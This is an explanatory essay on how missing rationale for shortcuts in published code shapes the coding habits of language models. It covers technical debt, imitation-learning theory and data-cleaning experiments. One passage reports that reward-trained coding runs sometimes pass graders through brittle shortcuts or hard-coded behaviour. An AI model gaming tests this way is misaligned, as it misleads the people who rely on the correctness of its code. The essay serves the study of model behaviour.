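# How code corpora that omit the reasons for shortcuts shape model coding habits

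## Shortcuts in code, the reasons for them, and how models learn from both

Language models learn to write software largely from published code. That code contains many shortcuts, which are deliberate choices to leave a program slower, less checked or less complete than it could be. Many shortcuts are sound engineering because the extra work would bring no benefit. But whether a shortcut is sound often depends on the circumstances in which the program runs, and programmers often don't record those in the code. A model trained on the code alone sees the shortcut but not the reason for it, and may therefore learn to use shortcuts where they don't belong.

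Take a small invented script that a shop runs every night to import a supplier's price list. It contains three shortcuts, and here its author has explained each of them:

```python
import time

def import_prices(supplier, shop):
    supplier.start_export()
    # TODO: remove once the supplier fixes bug 812. Its API reports
    # the export as ready about a second too early.
    time.sleep(2)
    items = [parse(row) for row in supplier.read_rows()]

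    # Comparing every pair is fine: the contract caps the list at 50.
    for i, a in enumerate(items):
        for b in items[i + 1:]:
            if a["code"] == b["code"]:
                raise ValueError("duplicate item: " + a["code"])

    shop.save(items)

def parse(row):
    # No checks here: our gateway has already rejected malformed
    # rows and impossible prices.
    code, price = row.split(",")
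    return {"code": code, "price": float(price)}
```

The version that reaches a public website may well look like this instead:

```python
import time

def import_prices(supplier, shop):
    supplier.start_export()
    time.sleep(2)  # TODO
    items = [parse(row) for row in supplier.read_rows()]

    for i, a in enumerate(items):
        for b in items[i + 1:]:
            if a["code"] == b["code"]:
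                raise ValueError("duplicate item: " + a["code"])

    shop.save(items)

def parse(row):
    code, price = row.split(",")
    return {"code": code, "price": float(price)}
```

Both versions behave identically, and both are fine in this shop, but the same lines cause trouble elsewhere. On a list of 50 items, the nested loop makes at most 1,225 comparisons, which takes well under a second. On a list of 50,000 items it makes about 1.25 billion, where a faster method would need only 50,000 lookups. The parser is safe behind the gateway, but behind a public web form it would let a stranger set a negative price, or a price of "nan" (not a number), which Python's `float` function accepts. The two-second sleep doesn't matter in a nightly job, but inside a loop over 10,000 records it adds five and a half hours. Once the supplier fixes the bug, even the original script no longer needs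 it.

### Debt, smells and reasons

"Technical debt" is one of several overlapping terms that software engineers use for shortcuts in code. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced it in 1992 as a comparison with borrowing money. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020) quotes him as writing, "A little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly." *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) reports the definition that researchers later agreed on, which covers design and code choices that are expedient now but can make later changes costlier or impossible. The guide adds that the debt matters only if someone plans to change the system.

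By that standard, the sleep is technical debt because someone has to remember to remove it. The loop creates almost no debt unless the contract changes. Copying the parser into a public web form would cause immediate harm rather than create technical debt.

Self-admitted technical debt, or SATD, is a comment in which a developer says that the code is unfinished or suboptimal. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) gives "HACK: temporary workaround" as a typical example. *Understanding the Effectiveness of LLMs in Automated Self-Admitted Technical Debt Repayment* (Sheikhaei, Tian and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to admissions in commit messages and issue reports, and cites earlier findings that 2.4% to 31% of source files contain SATD.

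Some of these comments admit a shortcut without explaining it. When Selvanayagam and her co-authors sorted a sample by hand, they found some that contained little or nothing beyond the word TODO, like the one in the bare script. The longer TODO in the annotated script belongs to a more informative type, which Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) named "on-hold" debt in *Wait For It*, where the comment states the event that the developer is waiting for. Their example comes from the open-source project Apache Camel, where a developer had copied code from another class and noted that it could be removed once a certain method stopped being final or a particular bug in the Spring framework was resolved. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* points out that such a comment becomes wrong documentation after the event. The annotated script's other two comments are not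 SATD, because they justify the code rather than admit a fault in it, so a count of TODOs would miss them.

A code smell is a pattern in code that suggests a maintenance problem without being a bug. The term seems to come from the programmer Kent Beck. The *Code Smell* page of an early programmers' wiki stresses that a smell is a hint, "not a certainty". A good idiom can count as a smell because people often misuse it, and the nested loop is a good candidate for this kind of smell. A static analyser, which flags patterns in code without running it, could flag the loop in both versions of the script, because the contract that justifies the loop is not part of the pattern.

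The bare script lacks rationale, the recorded reason for a choice in code, wherever someone wrote it down. *CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025), a tool for analysing commit messages (the notes programmers attach to saved changes), separates the decision, the reason for it, and the facts that support it. In the script, waiting two seconds is a decision, the supplier's premature "ready" signal is the reason, and the bug number is a supporting fact.

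Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, use a finer division that includes the goal of a change, the need behind it, the constraints on it and the alternatives that developers discussed but did not adopt. In their opening example, this information is spread across several sources. The goal is in the message of a commit to OkHttp, a Java library for web requests, which reads "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN lets a client and server agree on a protocol). The need, a call that was not thread-safe and could crash the program, appears in two issue threads, with a further hint in the class documentation. One of the threads also records the workarounds that developers considered. Someone who saw only the commit would learn that the ALPN code was removed, but not when removing it is a good idea.

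### When the same text is right and wrong

Hidden context means facts that an author knew when choosing a shortcut but that are missing from the model's input. Which facts are hidden depends on how much text that input includes. A contract in a filing cabinet is hidden from every model, but a validation routine in the next file is hidden only from models that process one file at a time.

*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) describes a function that refunds a customer by adding a credit and then marking the order as refunded. Suppose the server crashes between those two steps and an operator runs the job again. In the default mode of Python's `sqlite3` library, the unfinished credit is lost in the crash, so the customer gets the money only once. In autocommit mode, which saves each statement immediately, the credit survives and the second run pays the customer again. The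 function receives its database connection from its caller, so its own code doesn't show which mode is in use or whether running it again is safe.

To see how often this matters, Mahmud and colleagues crashed model-written solutions at each point where the solutions write data, in both modes. Of 1,092 working database solutions that never left data half-updated in the default mode, 54% left data half-updated in autocommit mode. Because models wrote these programs, the figure doesn't directly measure what models learn from human code, but it shows that a program can depend heavily on a fact that appears nowhere in its code.

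Hidden context also makes it harder to tell a justified shortcut from a careless one. Martin Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, divides debt into prudent and reckless, and separately into deliberate and inadvertent. A team that weighs the consequences and decides to ship early takes on prudent, deliberate debt, and the shortcut may never be worth fixing if the code is rarely changed. A team that knows better but goes "quick and dirty" because it thinks it has no time is usually being reckless.

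Three programmers might write the same nested loop for different reasons. One has read the contract and knows about the cap of 50. Another knows that nested loops are slow on long lists but doesn't check how long this one can get. The third has never learned a faster method, so hasn't really taken a shortcut, because there was no choice to make. A colleague reviewing the code could ask the programmer for the reason, but a model in training has only the code and whatever other text is in its context.

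### Where a habit could enter

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the usual stages of training a coding model as pretraining, then fine-tuning, then in some cases reinforcement learning. A model could pick up a coding habit at any of these stages.

In pretraining, a model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text and code, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. In the bare script, a two-second sleep follows the call that starts the export, so training on that script makes the model slightly more likely to predict a sleep after similar calls. Over a whole corpus, the model's predictions move towards the shortcut's base rate, which is how often it appears across all the situations that look the same in the text.

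Whether two pieces of code look the same to a model depends on what its developers show it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose weights anyone can download. The team pretrained it further on single files, about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories, and pull requests (proposed changes to a project), which it paired with the text of linked issues where it could. It also raised the amount of text the model takes in at once from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens. An open training recipe, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), devotes 20% of its training tokens to repositories and orders the files so that related code is adjacent. A model trained on such data may well see a check that lives in a neighbouring file, and the issues will include some of the reasons for shortcuts, but the data won't include the shop's contract with its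 supplier.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so the habits a model learns at this stage depend on who or what chooses them. The Qwen Team had an agent test candidate answers as a user would, discarded those that did not work, and ranked others with a model that scored accuracy, usefulness and style. The import script would probably pass the first check with all three shortcuts in place, since it runs and does its job.

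Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that a grader scores well, such as code that passes tests. A slow loop can pass a test that uses only ten items, and a well-placed sleep can make a flaky test pass. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that some successful runs rely on brittle shortcuts or hard-coded behaviour. The team gave such runs less weight or removed them from the training data. It also deleted the version history and commit metadata from its training tasks so that the model could not look up the answer there. This is a sensible precaution, but it also removes one of the places where programmers record their reasons.

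### The rate of shortcuts and their placement

Suppose that 100 functions look alike, that each has to check a list for duplicates, and that in 30 of them the list is always short. Programmers who know the lengths use a nested loop in exactly those 30. A model that uses it in 30 functions without regard to length has the same rate, so counting loops would show no difference. But on average, only 9 of the model's loops check short lists, while 21 check long ones. The question is whether models use shortcuts at about the right overall rate but in the wrong places.

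The closest measurement concerns one kind of shortcut, the stub, which is a function body that a programmer has deliberately left empty or filled with a placeholder such as `pass`. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, gave open models real files from GitHub, cut off just before a function's body. When an earlier function in the file was a stub, the median model left the new one as a stub 34.5% of the time. In the original files, that function was a stub 34.3% of the time.

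So the models left stubs at almost exactly the right rate, but were less accurate about where they put them. An earlier stub raised the share of functions that the programmer had written but the models wrongly left unwritten from 0.5% to 7.1%. Since the total was about right, the models must also have filled in a similar number of functions that the programmer had left empty.

This error is modest, and the models chose correctly in most cases. Zhang and colleagues tested open models that continue a file from where it stops, and the habit vanished when they let chat-tuned models answer freely. Some of the close match may be recall, because many of the files were probably in the training data. The earlier stub is also a visible cue, so the experiment shows that models can match the rate of shortcuts while misplacing some of them, but not that missing reasons cause this.

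The complaint that models write bad code covers other faults besides putting shortcuts in the wrong places. A model might use too many shortcuts everywhere, make plain mistakes that no circumstances would excuse, or be too cautious and re-validate, in every function, input that the program has already checked. Counting bugs or code smells in a model's output will catch some of these faults, but it is a poor way to measure misplaced shortcuts, because someone has to know whether each shortcut suited its situation. The remedies also differ. Training a model to use fewer shortcuts helps if it uses too many, but if it only puts them in the wrong places, the same training also removes the ones that were right.

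Nobody appears to have run the most direct test, which would train matched models on the same real shortcuts, with the true reasons in one training set and not in the other. That leaves room for four views of what causes models' coding habits, and more than one of them may be partly right:

- Because the text omits the facts that justified each shortcut, a model learns the average habit for situations that look alike and applies it to all of them.
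- The trouble is flawed code in the corpus, whatever the reasons behind it, and *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) does find that code models tend to reproduce bugs over fixes, though how strongly depends on which versions they saw in training.
- Models can work out much of the missing context from the surrounding text: in *The Invisible Lottery* (2026), a prompt that mentioned a prototype led models to use `eval`, a risky Python function that runs text as code, in 69.7% of outputs, against 6.1% for one that mentioned an interview.
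- For coding agents, which read, edit and run code over many steps, reward training matters more than the corpus, because it reinforces whatever gets past the grader.

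## The view that unrecorded reasons teach models an average habit

The case for this view comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Pretraining on published code is much the same thing on a huge scale, with programmers as the experts and each next token as the action. Cloning can fail when the expert acted on information missing from the recording, and researchers have worked out fairly precisely under what conditions it does.

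### The average over hidden situations

Call the programmer's choice *a*, the text that the model sees *x*, and the hidden context *c*. The programmer chooses with both *x* and *c* in view, but the model has only *x*. Pretraining therefore moves its predictions towards the base rate of each choice, which is

P(a | x) = Σ_c P(a | x, c) · P(c | x)

This number is the average of the programmers' habits across all possible contexts, weighted by how common each context is among pieces of code that look the same.

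Suppose that 100 functions look alike on the page. Thirty of them receive input that has already been checked upstream, and their programmers skip validation in 27 (90%). The other 70 take input straight from users, and their programmers skip validation in 7 (10%). A model that has learned this corpus perfectly therefore skips validation 34% of the time in both groups. On average, that is about 10 of the functions with checked input and about 24 of those that take input from users.

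More data of the same kind would not help. Pretraining scores a model by its average error in predicting the next token, measured in bits. For this choice, the best possible score is 0.92 bits for a model that cannot tell the two groups apart and 0.47 bits for one that can. The missing fact accounts for the difference of nearly half a bit, and a larger model trained on the same text cannot remove it.

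*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes sampling from the formula's average as equivalent to guessing the hidden fact at random, in proportion to how common it is, and then acting as confidently as someone who had observed it. The output doesn't show that the model guessed. In the validation example, the model in effect guesses whether there is a gateway, then writes the code that a programmer who knew the guess was correct would write.

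The error can also be unneeded validation. A tool that always takes the model's most likely option, instead of sampling, never skips validation, because 34% is less than half. That is safe, but it adds checks to 27 functions whose programmers had good reason to leave them out. If the group sizes were swapped, so that 70 functions took trusted input and 30 took input from users, the average skip rate would be 66%, and the same tool would never validate anything. Missing reasons can therefore lead to too many checks or too few, depending on the base rate and on how the tool chooses from the model's predictions.

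Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the same result for distillation, in which a student language model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. Their teacher sees a worked solution to a maths problem and their student sees only the problem, so the best the student can do is match the teacher's average over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. The remaining error equals the information that the teacher's choices carry about the solution, just as the half bit above is the information that a programmer's skip carries about the source of the input.

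### What a written reason changes

Some programmers do record why they skipped a check. Suppose they put the reason in a comment above the function, so the model reads it before the code, and let *r* be the share of the 27 justified skips that have such a comment. A model can easily learn to skip validation after a comment about an upstream check. The effect on functions without a comment is less obvious. There are 100 − 27*r* of these, and 34 − 27*r* of them skip validation, so their skip rate is (34 − 27*r*) / (100 − 27*r*).

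| Share of justified skips with a reason (r) | Skip rate in functions without a reason | Share of functions without a reason that take trusted input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 33.1% | 29.0% |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 19.1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 4.1% |

When programmers explain only one justified skip in twenty, a missing comment is almost no evidence that a function needs validation, because most justified skips have no comment either. When they explain every one, a function without a comment very probably takes input from users, and the model can learn to validate that input. To halve the skip rate from 34% to 17%, programmers would have to explain about 76% of their justified skips. A small improvement in commenting would therefore teach a model what to do when it sees a reason but barely change its default habit. How large *r* is in real code is an empirical question, which a later section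 discusses.

The table describes functions where someone else has already written the comment or left it out. A model that writes a whole function by itself writes the comment too. Even at r = 1, the same formula has it writing "input already checked upstream" in 27 functions out of 100, whether or not anything upstream checks the input, and only about 8 of those comments would be true. It then skips validation in those 27 functions and in 7 more, which brings the total back to 34. A model that has only learned to imitate written reasons can produce false ones as fluently as true ones, so written reasons help most when they come from somebody who knows the situation.

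### How a model misreads its own code

The functions in a real file usually share a context, because they sit behind the same gateway or public form. Once a programmer has skipped validation in one function, the chance that the file takes trusted input rises from 30% to 27/34, or 79%. The chance that the programmer also skips it in the next function rises to about 74%, which is 27/34 × 0.9 + 7/34 × 0.1.

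The pattern the model learns is true of programmers, but it does not hold for code that the model writes itself. The model first skipped validation at the 34% average rate, regardless of where the input came from, so the chance that the input is trusted is still 30%. Yet the probability that it skips validation in the next function rises to 74%, and after a second skip to 88%. If it had validated the input in the first function, the probability of a skip in the next would have been 14%.

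Across many files, the model still skips 34% of the time, but the skips cluster, so some files have hardly any checks. The more serious harm comes when later evidence should correct the first guess. Suppose the model, after one skip, reads a line that is four times as common in public code as in trusted code. The chance of trusted input should fall from 30% to about 10%, and the skip rate to 18%. A model that counts its own skip as evidence of trusted input puts the chance at 49% and skips about half the time.

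Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error a self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that watches the expert without this knowledge learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. But when the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when it should predict 50%.

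The remedy uses the distinction in causal inference between conditioning on an action and intervening. Conditioning treats the action as evidence about the world, which makes sense when an informed expert took it. Intervening, written do(a), treats the action as affecting what happens next but not as evidence about what was already the case. For the model's own skip, intervening means keeping the chance of trusted input at 30% until there is real evidence.

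Ortega and his co-authors then simulated a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms. One of five arms paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert chose the best arm in 60% of rounds, and the imitator did not know which arm that was. They printed three runs of twenty rounds for each way of treating past actions. When the imitator conditioned on its own choices, one run found the best arm, another chose the same bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds, and the third mostly stuck to a different bad arm. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms, and all three runs had largely settled on the best one by the end. These six runs only illustrate the effect, but the mathematics behind it doesn't depend on them.

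The same paper applies the argument to language models. A prompt contains words from people, who have information the model lacks, followed by words from the model, and a plain next-token predictor treats both as the same kind of evidence. The paper concludes that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". It also warns that if a model's output goes back into the training corpus, retraining will confirm the model's mistakes. In the validation example, suppose half the functions in a later corpus came from a model that skips validation in 34% of functions, whether public or not. The overall skip rate would still be 34%, but the share of public functions that skip validation would rise from 10% to 22%.

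Language models show something like this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own past errors. Letting the model Gemma3 12B see only its most recent turns improved its performance considerably. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which builds on that work, reports that the effect did not depend on model size but disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. The task was to look up numbers and keep a running sum, so the model had every fact it needed. The experiments therefore show that models can take their own output as a guide to what should come next, but not that they draw false conclusions about a hidden context. They also suggest that explicit reasoning can break the habit, at least on simple tasks.

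### When copying an expert can work

An imitator can sometimes do as well as an expert even when some of the expert's reasons are hidden. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when this is guaranteed. In their running example, a drone films highway traffic and records the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind also reacts to. In a simplified version with two-valued variables, the driver always reacts correctly and earns a reward of 1. Given only what the drone records, the tail light is equally likely to be on or off, so the driver is equally likely to react either way. An imitator that copies those frequencies perfectly earns only 0.5 on average.

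Cloning works if the imitator sees everything the expert used and nothing else hidden influences the expert's choice. If the imitator sees less, success is guaranteed only when the visible information separates the choice from every hidden factor that also affects the result. In the driving example, the tail light causes trouble because it affects both what the driver should do and how well that action turns out. If the light influenced the driver without affecting the outcome, cloning would still work. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar condition for standard cloning to succeed.

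By the same test, leaving a reason out of code is harmful when the reason would have shown readers where the shortcut is safe. A programmer may prefer one of two equally good sorting functions out of habit, and a model loses nothing by copying the average preference. The gateway is different because it affects both whether the programmer skips validation and whether skipping it is safe.

One of their experiments suggests that extra information can make cloning worse. In a simulation based on highway data, an imitator that used only the speed of the car in front almost exactly reproduced the expert's results, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions. For a naive clone that also used the braking of a car to the left, the distance was 0.2937. That car's braking depended partly on the hidden tail light and partly on the weather, which also affected the outcome, so the clone learned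 a misleading association. By analogy, a longer stretch of code could give a model more cues that accompany a shortcut but don't make it safe.

The guarantee is demanding because the imitator has to match the expert in every possible world that fits the same causal diagram. When the guarantee fails, imitation may still succeed with the particular probabilities at hand, and Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give an algorithm that finds some of these cases. Their theorem for cloning therefore shows where copying is unsafe to rely on, even though it may sometimes work there.

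A recording can omit both facts the expert knew and facts the expert didn't know. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, illustrate the difference with airline ticket prices. The people who set an airline's profit margins know about seasonal demand and coming events, which the dataset leaves out. They don't know how operating costs are about to change, yet those costs also affect the final price. When the expert knew the missing facts, the best possible imitator averages the expert's decisions over those facts, based on what the history reveals about them. Missing facts that the expert didn't know bias a plain clone further, because it treats the effects of changing costs as the expert's intentions.

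A comment can fill only the first kind of gap. The programmer behind the gateway could have written down that it exists. But if a project template left out the checks in a whole family of functions without anyone noticing, the omission would look deliberate, and no programmer could have recorded the reason because nobody decided to leave them out. The method that Shao and her co-authors propose for such cases assumes that disturbances add to the expert's action and become unrelated over time. It did better than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, but neither assumption has an obvious counterpart in a source file.

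### Training on the model's own actions

If part of the trouble is that a model treats its own actions as an expert's, one answer is to train it on situations its own actions produced, which is called on-policy training. Plain cloning is off-policy, because the expert produced every situation in the data. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compares the two when the expert knows a hidden fact that the learner could gradually discover.

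They started with a version of the bandit problem in which one of five arms is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one but sometimes slips. After every choice, the learner gets a signal of whether it was right, but the signal is sometimes wrong. They compared two ways of calculating the odds, one that counts the learner's own past choices as expert choices and one that does not. They ran both for 2,000 steps, over 100 trials, at many levels of expert error and signal error.

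The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert at some settings and failed badly at others. A slight change in either error rate could make it fail. In the failing cases, it picked an arm at random and kept choosing it through 2,000 steps of feedback, so it was right one time in five. Since both learners calculated their odds exactly, neither a weak model nor a shortage of demonstrations can explain the failure.

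This habit of repeating the last action is called latching. Engineers had already seen it in systems that learned to steer, brake or accelerate from human driving, and it resembles the run of skipped checks in the validation example. The learner needs its history to infer the hidden fact, but that history can also lead it to copy whatever it did first.

Swamy and colleagues also tested neural networks on two simulated bodies, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged one called Ant. In each run the expert was given a randomly chosen target speed. The HalfCheetah learner was given only whether it was running above or below that speed, and the Ant learner received the target only after 200 steps. The cloning learners had 25 demonstrations. The on-policy learners used DAgger, a method in which the learner acts, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation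 that came up, and the learner retrains on those actions. Adding the last five steps of history made cloning worse on both bodies. It did not cause a sharp drop for DAgger, which eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. Each result comes from only four training runs, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

The theory also explains why early mistakes do so much harm to a clone. The guarantee for on-policy training depends on the error that remains in the long run, while the guarantee for cloning depends on the sum of all the errors, and for some problems the cloning guarantee can't be improved. In one proof, a learner has a 1/(t + 1) chance of walking off a cliff at step t. The chance shrinks towards zero, but the sum of the chances grows without limit, and a learner that falls once loses everything after that.

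To teach a model which functions a skip belongs in, on-policy training on code would need either a reviewer who knows about the gateway or a test that sends a malformed row and fails. Without either, the training can still stop the model from treating its own skip as evidence, and so lower the chance of another skip from 74% back to 34%.

An experiment by Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, shows that one of these two effects can shrink while the other barely changes. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on games in which an expert opens a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings never change, so the model can learn them. The other five are random in each game, and only the expert knows them. The trained model guessed those five settings and then predicted that the lock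 would be open, as it always was when the expert had finished. Further training on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, made its predictions more realistic and cut the researchers' measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. But the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

On-policy training can also help for reasons unrelated to hidden context. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask why on-policy distillation often does better in practice when learning from fixed demonstrations can be optimal in theory. They attribute the gap to noise, meaning that the learner sees only an imperfect version of the expert it is supposed to match. So if a coding model improves after training on its own output, that alone doesn't show that missing reasons were the problem.

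### How far the argument carries over to code

The argument's weakest point is its premise that the functions look alike. Programmers leave clues about context in names, imports, file paths and neighbouring code, often without meaning to. Suppose that 90% of the functions with trusted input have names that begin with "internal", as do 10% of the public ones. A model that uses this clue skips validation 74% of the time when the name begins with "internal" and 14% of the time when it doesn't. It skips validation in about 14 of the 70 public functions, compared with 24 for a model without the clue and 7 for the programmers. This one imperfect clue removes about 60% of the excess, and a real file may hold dozens. Ortega and colleagues accept the point and write that where observations reveal enough about the hidden facts, the effect of the delusion may be negligible.

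Better models may also get more out of the same clues. Hossain and colleagues cut off a student model's incorrect maths solutions partway, then had either the student or a teacher model with the worked solution continue them. With 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the teacher recovered the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. With 4 billion, the figures were 67% and 50%. The gap shrank by more than half, but a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a stronger student can work out what the teacher was reading. A nested loop doesn't contain the information needed to deduce a supplier's contract. Scale should therefore help only with context that leaves traces in the text.

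A coding agent could also look for the information it lacks. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation with models that answer questions about images. The teacher model saw an enlarged crop of the relevant part, while the student saw the whole image, in which that part was tiny. Students trained with four published methods agreed with false claims about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. They also used the zoom tool on only 7% to 59% of questions, while the original model used it on every one. The teacher already had the close-up, so it never demonstrated how to search for one.

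This is probably the closest parallel in large models to a programmer who skips validation because of a gateway. The finished code lacks the check but doesn't record that the programmer first looked at the gateway's configuration to make sure. A model trained on such code may learn to skip validation without learning to look first. Dai and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to train the student to decide when and where to zoom and then answer from the enlarged view. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 5.5 points higher on average than one that had only copied the teacher's answers, and it agreed with fewer false claims than any of the four earlier students. The remedy works because the student already has the image it enlarges. An agent that can open the gateway's configuration could check it in the same way, but an agent that would need to read a paper contract could not.

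The evidence that student models also copy a teacher's certainty is more mixed. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to match a teacher that could see expert demonstrations. The training raised the model's average stated confidence on science questions from 90% to 97%, and its accuracy from 31% to 49%. The model was overconfident before the training, which narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

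None of these experiments used a model that writes code, and most used small problems in which the researchers chose exactly what to hide. They show that an imitator without the expert's information will average over it and may then misread its own actions. How many of the misplaced shortcuts in real code this explains depends on how often the context is truly invisible, which can't be worked out from the theory. Code models tend to repeat flaws already in their context, but that could simply be because bad code usually comes with more bad code.

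The formula gives the same average whether the hidden context is a good reason or a bad one. If the 30 programmers who usually skip validation do so because of a deadline rather than a gateway, every number in the first example stays the same. The model still skips validation 34% of the time, but most of the skips it learned from were never justified, and the programmers could truthfully comment only that they ran out of time.

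## The view that flawed code in the corpus is the cause, whatever its reasons

A deadline can explain why a programmer skipped a check, but it doesn't make the shortcut safe. If most shortcuts in published code are like that, explaining them would teach a model little, and removing them would be simpler. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, trace code smells to programmers who are short of time, programmers who don't know better, and experienced programmers who leave a smell alone because the code still works. On the view that flawed code is the cause, these differences don't matter, because a model reproduces the flaws in its training data whatever the reasons for them, and the remedy is to change that data.

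The effect of flawed code is easier to test than the effect of missing reasons, because researchers don't have to find out why each shortcut exists. They can delete or rewrite the flawed functions in a training set, train the same model separately on the original and edited sets, and compare the code the two resulting models write.

### Deleting flagged functions

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They collected Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of source code, and kept those with a docstring, a description written at the top of a function. The model was trained to write the whole function from its description and first line. They used 4.4 million examples for training and another 551,641 for the final test.

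Semgrep, a static analyser, checked the training functions against 686 rules and flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98%. Another 0.84% were not valid Python. The team then fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open coding model, one on all the functions and the other on the 4.16 million left after removing the flagged and invalid ones. Both copies then wrote a function for each of the 551,641 test descriptions.

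Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the model trained on the full dataset and 2.16% of those from the model trained on cleaned data. Improta and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.37, which looks large beside a fall of less than two thirds because their test is paired, so the ratio covers only the descriptions on which the two models differed. The figures imply that only the full-data model wrote a flagged function for about 24,000 descriptions, and only the cleaned-data model did for about 3,800.

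The deletion barely reduced correctness. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests, the full-data model solved 51% and the cleaned-data model 50%, a difference well within the range of chance. Before either fine-tuning, the original model solved 39%, and Semgrep flagged 7.09% of its functions.

This is good evidence that flawed examples in fine-tuning data cause flaws in the output. Both models had the same starting point and training settings, and their training sets differed by less than 6%. Earlier work by Cotroneo and colleagues, which Improta and colleagues discuss, also suggested this, but it used fewer than 700 functions and simulated an attacker who deliberately plants vulnerable code. The larger experiment used ordinary public code with its existing flaws, but it covers only one model, one language and one stage of training.

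The experiment also can't show whether explaining the shortcuts would have worked as well as deleting them. Before training, Improta and colleagues removed all inline comments so that the models would learn to produce only code. If the import script had been in their data, its notes about the supplier's bug, the contract and the gateway would have been removed. Some reasons may have survived in the descriptions, but the team had cut these down to sentences about what the function does, with a limit of 50 words and punctuation marks. So the full-data model learned from shortcuts with nearly all of their explanations missing, while the cleaned-data model saw neither the shortcuts nor their explanations.

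Of the 686 rules, 582 concern security and only seven concern performance, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow loops. The team also left out functions that contain only `pass`, which excludes many stubs. But one shortcut from the import script, a fixed sleep, was the fourth most common violation of Python best practice in the training data. Improta and colleagues describe it as mostly a workaround for timing problems.

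### Flaws that are rare in the corpus

If models simply copied flaws, the kinds of flaw in their output should resemble those in their training data. The table compares the two. Its last column, calculated from the published shares and totals, shows how much the number of flags fell from the full-data model to the cleaned-data model.

| Kind of flaw | Share of flags in the training data | Share in the full-data model's output | Share in the cleaned-data model's output | Fall in number after deletion |
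|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | about 53% | 25% | 21% | 75% |
| Maintainability | about 20% | 65% | 61% | 71% |
| Security | about 20% | 7% | 12% | 45% |
| Correctness | about 6% | 3% | 6% | 32% |

Best-practice flaws fit the idea of copying quite well, with about 3.7 per 100 functions in the training data and 3.3 per 100 in the full-data model's output. Maintainability flaws don't fit, because they rose from about 1.4 per 100 functions to 8.7.

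Two patterns account for most of that rise. In one, the model omits the parentheses from a call, so `return self.is_ready` returns the function itself instead of its result. In the other, it writes an `if` statement whose two branches do the same thing. Improta and colleagues note that people rarely write either. Both look more like a small model's mistakes than like shortcuts that programmers took for reasons the corpus omits.

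Yet deleting the flawed examples cut the maintainability flaws by 71%, so the training data must have played some part. Perhaps a few bad examples have a disproportionate effect, or perhaps cleaner data improves a model's code in general. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. It also doesn't explain the 22,466 flags that remained in the cleaned-data model's output, even though Semgrep had found nothing to flag in its fine-tuning data. Some of those habits could come from pretraining, whose data the team could not inspect.

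In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) gave 1,000 small Java tasks to four models released between 2021 and 2023. Half the tasks came from textbooks and half from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and each had a human solution. Three static analysers found rule violations in both human and model code, but more in the models' code, with an average of 19.4 in each human solution and between 27.6 and 35.8 in the models' solutions.

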